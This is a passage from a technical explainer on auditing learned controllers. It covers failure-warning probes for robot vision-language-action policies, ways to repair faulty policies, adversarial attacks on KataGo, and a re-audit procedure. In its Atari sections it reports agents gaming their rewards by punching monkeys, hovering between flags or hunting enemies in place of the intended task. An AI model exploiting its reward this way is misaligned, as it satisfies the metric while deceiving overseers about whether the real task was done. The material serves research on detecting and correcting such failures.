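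A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for instance by pushing steadily against a closed drawer. To catch such failures, Sentinel uses a separate vision-language model to check whether the task is still progressing. Agia tested the monitor on diffusion policies for closing a box and covering an object in simulation, and for tucking in a chair with a real robot. A stall is recognisable only after it has lasted a while, so this check detects failures already under way, whereas inconsistent plans may appear earlier.

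### Looking for a warning in the activations

Several studies from 2026 train a probe on a VLA's activations to predict failure. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a failing case higher than a successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The highest figure comes from *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026). They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. A probe they trained to recognise the steps shortly before a failure had an AUROC of 0.972. They also tested a simple measure of uncertainty, how much the actions varied when the image was jittered slightly. Its AUROC was 0.496, about chance. A policy can evidently be about to fail without its actions becoming unstable.

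But the probe's training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so Mahato and Ren call this a retrospective result. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 episodes, so it couldn't test the probe. The probe also raised 3.32 warnings per episode with unaltered images, even though Mahato and Ren had set the alarm threshold on those same episodes. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails with unaltered images too, but an operator would soon start ignoring them.

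A correct warning can also come too late. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimate each run's point of no return by restoring saved simulator states and letting OpenVLA continue from each one several times. They define this point as the moment after which no more than 10% of the continuations succeed. Before it, their probe had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). The table shows how the alarm threshold affects the probe's usefulness.

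| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

OpenVLA's success rate on these tasks ranged from 12% on one to at least 80% on another, so a probe could do better than chance just by recognising the task.

The probe reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features drawn from many. Examining these features can help explain what a warning means. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and in the videos the gripper often hovered near a moka pot without moving it. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe such features, then tested how well the descriptions predicted which new clips would activate them. The average AUROC was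 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. An auditor can use the better descriptions to choose tests, such as changing the pot's position or handle and counting the failures.

### New tasks and altered scenes

A monitor is most valuable in conditions that nobody tested, but one that raises an alarm whenever the input looks unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) can raise many false alarms. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times with seven kinds of change to the scene, camera, instruction or robot. It failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera view and 27.5% of runs with a changed layout. More than half of all the runs succeeded, but a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would raise an alarm in all 1,400.

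They then predicted each run's outcome after 60 actions, always testing on a task that the predictor hadn't been trained on:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Kind of change | 0.674 |
| Actions so far | 0.776 |
| Kind of change and actions | 0.791 |
| Kind of change and activations | 0.834 |
| All three | 0.850 |

This is decent evidence that activations contain useful information that the actions don't. But the gain from adding them was moderate, about 0.06, and the predictor had trained on all seven kinds of change. Activations also aren't always better than actions. The SAFE detector, which uses activations without actions, scored 0.741 or 0.806 depending on its design, while a detector that used actions and the instruction scored 0.813.

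False alarms were again a problem. After 60 actions, 12.5% of the runs that eventually succeeded were above the alarm threshold, but 50.7% had crossed it at some point. Stopping the robot at every alarm would have interrupted about half of the successful runs.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. Their probe, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of each failed run before the failure, because later activations reflect a failure that has already happened. Each score in the table below is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20. Each cell gives the score on new runs of familiar tasks, then on unfamiliar tasks. LIBERO-10 is another name for LIBERO-Long,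 LIBERO-X is a larger set of simulated tasks, and GR00T is another VLA.

| Setting | VLA-TuG | SAFE (recurrent) | Distance between activations | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75.1, 47.9 | 75.5, 34.9 | 85.7, 40.2 | 33.8, 36.4 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5, 47.4 | 74.1, 51.2 | 70.7, 29.2 | 24.2, 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9, 40.2 | 64.6, 40.4 | 69.6, 30.6 | 21.0, 28.0 |
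| LIBERO-X, new combinations of skill and object | 67.0, 47.0 | 64.7, 41.2 | 64.4, 22.3 | 25.6, 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8, 39.0 | 62.5, 30.1 | 71.2, 15.9 | 24.6, 21.5 |
| Real robot | 47.6, 25.8 | 44.5, 25.1 | 43.0, 19.6 | – |

The distance score uses Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between activations, to measure how much closer the current activations are to those from failed training runs than to those from successful ones. It does very well on familiar tasks and badly on most unfamiliar ones. The trained probes' performance drops less, which suggests that they have learned something more general. Because the distance score uses known failures, it differs from a plain out-of-distribution score, and the comparison doesn't show whether probes beat scores of that kind. STAC is close to random in several settings, which is a poor result for VLAs but doesn't contradict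 its use with diffusion policies.

On an unfamiliar task with a real robot, even VLA-TuG is barely better than random alarms. The exact scores also depend on another model, Gemini, which Podolinsky and colleagues used to label when each failure began in the videos.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) report another negative result in *SAFECAST*. They tested SAFE on real robots with clutter, new objects and different lighting, and measured F1, which is high only when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With $\pi_0$, SAFE averaged 0.41 over a range of alarm thresholds, while raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With $\pi_0$-FAST, the figures were 0.75 and 0.77. Always predicting failure scores well here because about 60% of the runs failed.

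SAFE improved when the policies were rerun with distracting objects and reworded instructions, and these runs were used to train the detector and set its thresholds. Its F1 rose to 0.54 for $\pi_0$, which is still lower than always predicting failure would score, and to 0.81 for $\pi_0$-FAST.

### How much an alarm means in service

Developers often set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms. This limit is guaranteed only when new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues tested two versions of the method on LIBERO-X. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in at most 21% of their experiments.

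The paper's own method looks for a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures, and returns none if it can't guarantee both limits. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments. In the others, the false-alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the limit. This is much better, and refusing a guarantee that the data can't support makes sense, but the method doesn't guarantee anything for unfamiliar tasks.

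Alarms also mean less when failures are rare. With a failure rate $p$, a share $D$ of failures caught in time and a share $F$ of successes with false alarms, the chance that an alarm is a timely warning of a real failure is

$$\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F},$$

leaving out alarms that come too late. At the middle threshold of Rogers and colleagues, $D$ is 0.55 and $F$ is 0.25. If half of the runs fail, as in their simulations, about 69% of the alarms are timely warnings. If the same rates held for a robot that fails in 5% of its runs, the figure would be about 10%, so an operator would stop the robot nine times for nothing to prevent one failure. An auditor should therefore estimate the failure rate in service before recommending a monitor, and measure its false alarms on successful runs from the place where the robot will work.

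## Changing the controller or design and auditing it again

Once an auditor has confirmed a failure regime, the engineers have to decide what to change. The policy may be choosing poor actions, or the plant's limits may mean that no available action prevents the failure. In the temperature plant $x'=1.2x+u$, for example, no policy can bring back a deviation above 5 if the actuator can't exceed a magnitude of 1, so retraining wouldn't help.

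An auditor with a simulator can check whether each failure was avoidable by restoring saved states from shortly before it and trying other actions. If some sequence of actions avoids the failure, a better policy could have avoided it too. If a thorough search finds none, the engineers should probably change the hardware or the operating range.

### Locating a broken part

A failure can also come from a broken part, which engineers should find before they change the policy. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the problem of diagnosing such faults in systems controlled by a learned policy. Its algorithm takes the policy, a simulator of the healthy system and the states observed during a run. If the healthy system would be very unlikely to produce those states, the algorithm searches for faults that would explain them.

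A weak fault model describes only how healthy parts behave. Engineers can use it to identify an abnormal part, which is enough to replace the part. A strong fault model also describes how each fault behaves, so engineers may be able to compensate for the fault.

In the temperature plant, a deviation of 1 should fall to 0.2 in one step under $u=-x$. If it falls only to 0.7, the cause could be either an actuator at half strength or a draught that adds 0.5 at every step. The next step distinguishes them, because the deviation falls to 0.49 with the weak actuator and to 0.64 with the draught. If faults come and go, the algorithm also has to consider whether the fault was present at each step.

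Natan and colleagues provide 63,000 recorded runs of seven simulated tasks for testing such algorithms. In each run, a fault replaces the policy's chosen action with another, either at every step or at random. Natan and colleagues don't report how well any algorithm does on these runs. The faults affect only the execution of actions, so the runs can't be used to test whether an algorithm would find a broken sensor or a flaw in the policy. Ziegler and colleagues' repairs to the walking robots' readings are better evidence about sensors.

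### Which repair suits which failure

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an input | The policy relies on a shortcut and can do the task without it | The input also carried useful information |
| Edit a rule | The controller in service is readable, and the auditor knows which rule is wrong | The edit overrides rules that were right |
| Change the reward | The policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task, or can't learn from the reward | The policy finds another unintended way to earn reward |
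| Retrain on the failure regime | Better actions exist, but the policy had little practice there | The policy gets worse elsewhere |
| Change the hardware or sensors | No available action avoids the failure, or the inputs don't reveal the danger | Earlier test results and proofs may not apply to the new plant |
| Restrict the operating range | Operators can recognise the regime in advance and can afford to avoid it | Lost work, or operators who ignore the limit |
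| Add a fallback controller | A monitor can detect the danger while recovery is still possible | False alarms and late switches |

### Removing inputs and editing rules

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari agents whose inputs are readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects. An engineer can remove any of these inputs and retrain the agent. Removing the opponent's paddle from the inputs corrected a Pong agent that had been following the paddle instead of the ball.

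Deleting inputs can also hurt performance. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 after the researchers removed the inputs they considered unimportant. These included all past positions and speeds, so the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving, which probably explains the drop.

Engineers may be able to fix a readable controller by editing it instead of retraining it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, copy neural policies into decision trees and print the trees as short Python programs. Their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six conditions. They replaced it with the ball's vertical position, and the edited program played the normal game about as well as before. Its performance also held up in a version where the opponent stands still after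 returning the ball.

Kohler and colleagues made a larger change in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. According to the manual, players should rescue as many divers as they can, but the agent earned its points by killing enemies and seldom brought a diver to the surface. They added one rule at the top of the program, which sends the submarine up whenever the first diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero. The program then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

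This is impressive for a single rule, but the paper doesn't report the game score after the edit. The new rule overrides all the others, including any that dodge sharks, so an auditor should also measure how long the submarine survives and how many divers it saves.

Editing a copy doesn't change the original network, so the edit helps only if the copy performs well enough to use and engineers deploy it. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots. In Tennis, two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better than a single 64-node program. In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated the programs as easier to correct than three alternatives. But they didn't correct any programs, so the survey doesn't show how often people edit the right rule.

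### Changing the reward

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. Agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained without guidance learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which also earns points. They never completed the level, but they averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, so an auditor who looked only at the score would have found nothing wrong.

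The researchers added a reward for climbing and for moving in the right direction along each floor. The new agents completed the level and scored more points, averaging 4,050. The earlier agents may therefore have punched monkeys because it was easier to learn, not because it earned more points.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because the researchers also deleted several inputs and 10 of the 18 actions, including every action that combined a movement with the fire button. Training one group of agents with only the new reward and another with only the deletions would have shown how much each change contributed.

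Adding a reward can create a new failure, as happened in the game Skiing. The skier has to pass between pairs of flags, but the reward for doing so arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent can't easily learn which turns earned it. Agents without guidance averaged −23,004 points, worse than random play (−17,098). Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being close to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. When they also rewarded speed, the average rose to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human.

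The first reward paid the agent at every step for being in a good position, so it could keep collecting by staying there. It is safer to pay for progress. If $\Phi(s)$ measures how good a state is, such as the distance to the flags with its sign reversed, the engineers can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, standing still earns almost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal. It therefore suits a reward that is right but hard to learn from, as in Skiing. If the original reward really does pay most for the wrong behaviour, the engineers have to change what it pays for.

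### Retraining from the steps that matter

The obvious way to retrain on a failure regime is to start every training run inside it. *RICE* compares this with a mixture of starting states,

$$\mu(s)=\beta\,d(s)+(1-\beta)\,\rho(s),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary distribution of starting states and $d$ the distribution of critical states. To find a critical state, the method runs the old policy for an episode and uses a version of StateMask to pick the step where replacing the action with a random one would matter most.

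The method also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A network $\hat f$ learns to predict the output of a fixed random network $f$ in the states the agent visits, and the bonus for reaching state $s'$ is proportional to $\lVert f(s')-\hat f(s')\rVert^2$. The prediction error is large in states the agent has seldom visited and shrinks as the agent returns to them.

For three of the eight tasks, the table gives the average reward after retraining. In the second one listed, the agent defends a computer network against a simulated attacker. Hopper is a one-legged robot.

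| Further training | Driving | Network defence | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | −23.64 | 3,559 |
| Ordinary starting states | 13.37 | −23.58 | 3,639 |
| Critical states only | 7.62 | −26.98 | 3,652 |
| Mixture of ordinary and random visited states | 11.72 | −25.94 | 3,649 |
| Mixture of ordinary and critical states (RICE) | 17.03 | −20.02 | 3,664 |

Starting every training run from a critical state made the driving and network-defence agents worse than before. *RICE* attributes this to overfitting. Those agents also trained without an exploration bonus, but in a separate test the same approach gave poor results even with the bonus. Starting a quarter or half of the runs from critical states generally worked best.

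The explanation clearly helped in driving and network defence, where mixing in random states did worse than ordinary further training. In Hopper, the differences between the methods were small, so there was little reason to compute an explanation.

These are average rewards, so they don't show whether any particular failure regime disappeared. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. Its theoretical guarantee assumes the old policy already visits every state the best policy would visit. If the old policy never reaches part of the failure regime, StateMask can't select states there, and the engineers have to add them by hand. They may also be able to drop some critical states, because the policy may already act well in them.

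### Leaving the policy alone

Changing the plant can be simpler than changing the policy. For example, lengthening the paddle made a toy version of Pong provably safe. Adding sensors makes sense when two situations require different actions but give the policy the same inputs, because retraining can't make the policy distinguish them.

Restricting the operating range rules out some uses of the system, and the auditor can estimate how many from the failure rule. For the delivery robot, refusing trips with more than 8 kg on a floor with friction below 0.4 would rule out 6% of trips and lower the fall rate from 5% to about 0.5%. If the operators can't measure the friction in advance, they could instead refuse every load above 8 kg, which would lower the fall rate to about 0.4% but rule out 20% of trips.

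A fallback controller has to take over while the plant can still recover. In the temperature plant with the limited actuator, a backup that starts cooling at full power when the deviation reaches 4 works if the actuator has no fault. If the actuator is at half strength, the plant can't recover from any deviation above 2.5, so the same backup starts too late. The auditor therefore has to test the switch to the backup under the faults it is meant to handle.

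For a design, the engineers can correct the learned model and optimise again. If the model overrates a combination of changes, as in the aerofoil example, refitting it with simulations of that combination should remove the error. But the optimiser may then exploit the model's other errors, so the engineers need to simulate the new design too.

### Go programs that kept losing

A repair can fix every known failure without removing the underlying weakness, as happened with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned to play the same strategy without computer help and beat several superhuman programs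 with it.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But researchers trained the attacker further, and it soon won 47% of games against a version of KataGo from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of the program and two other defences. In one, the program and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the architecture was causing the weakness. In the table, "visits" measure how much the program searches before each move, so more visits make it stronger.

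| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | None to the original | 65% at 4,096 visits; 91% at 512 visits to a different kind of attack |
| The same, with positions from both new attacks (May 2024) | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits to another attacker |
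| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attacker that won 91% of its games found a new weakness, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones. Most of the other attackers still used rings, with small changes to the shape or to the stones inside. The networks didn't generalise from one version to the next, although people see them as the same trick.

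The defences made the program harder to beat but did not fix the fault. After the nine rounds, the new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, but within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

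A delivery robot usually has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, so new failures may matter less than they do in Go. Testing the robot only on the failures engineers used to repair it would still be misleading, because those failures have become training data.

The same thing can happen without any training. Suppose the engineers try 20 repairs that all leave the true fall rate at 70%, and test each on 100 runs. The best of the 20 will show a fall rate of about 61% on average, purely by luck.

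### The second audit

1. Before the repair begins, the auditor sets aside some confirmed failures that the engineers may not see. It is best to hold out a whole part of the failure regime, such as the most slippery floors, because random runs from the same regime may be nearly identical to the ones used for the repair. If the engineers change the controller again after seeing the results, the auditor needs new held-out failures.
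2. The auditor builds a regression suite from conditions in which the old controller succeeded, covering the whole operating range. Some of those successes will have been lucky, so the auditor reruns both controllers with new random disturbances and compares their failures.
3. The auditor searches for failures of the repaired controller from scratch, with at least as many simulations as in the first audit. Replaying the old failures doesn't count as a search. It makes sense to look just outside the repaired regime, and in conditions that became rarer in training because of the repair.
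4. The auditor fits a new surrogate policy, because the old copy describes a controller that no longer exists. Comparing the two copies shows where the behaviour changed, and any change outside the failure regime is worth testing. Proofs about the old controller also have to be repeated.
5. The auditor writes down each claim with its evidence, along with the conditions that nobody tested.

Here is a record for an invented repair of the delivery robot. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

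| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Controller | Policy 2.0, tested in simulation and on 40 real trips |
| Definition of failure | The robot falls during a trip |
| Operating range | Payloads from 0 to 12 kg and friction from 0.2 to 1.0, in the proportions that the site expects |
| Fault in policy 1.0 | 70 falls in 100 fresh runs with over 8 kg and friction below 0.4. Halving the speed prevented 61 of the 70, so better actions existed |
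| Repair | Retraining, with 30% of runs starting in those conditions. The engineers used no runs with friction below 0.25 |
| Claim 1: the robot falls much less often with heavy loads on slippery floors | 6 falls in 100 fresh runs (2% to 13%), and 4 in 50 held-out runs with friction below 0.25 (2% to 19%) |
| Claim 2: it falls more often with light loads on fast turns | In 500 regression conditions, policy 2.0 fell 12 times and policy 1.0 fell 3 times. The new search led to the rule "under 1 kg and turning faster than 1.2 radians per second". In 100 fresh runs under that rule, policy 2.0 fell 22 times (14% to 31%) and policy 1.0 fell once |
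| Claim 3: it seldom falls elsewhere | 5 falls in 1,000 random runs outside both regimes (0.2% to 1.2%) |
| Refitted surrogate | In 18 of 20 refitted trees, the policy slows down for turns only with more than 1 kg on board. The best tree reproduced 17 of the 22 falls under claim 2 |
| Untested conditions | Ramps, worn wheels and loads that shift during a trip. The 40 real trips had no falls, which shows only that the real fall rate is probably below about 7% |
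| Decision | Do not release policy 2.0 yet. Limit the turning speed for loads under 1 kg, then repeat the audit |

The auditor can also estimate how the repair changes the overall fall rate. Suppose 6% of trips combine a heavy load with a slippery floor, 4% combine a light load with a fast turn, and both policies fall in 0.5% of the other trips. The repair then lowers the overall rate from about 4.7% to 1.7%, but about half of the remaining falls happen on light-load trips that used to be safe. If the turning limit makes those trips as safe as the others, the rate will drop to about 0.8%. The auditor has to confirm this with new runs, because the limit is another change to the controller.
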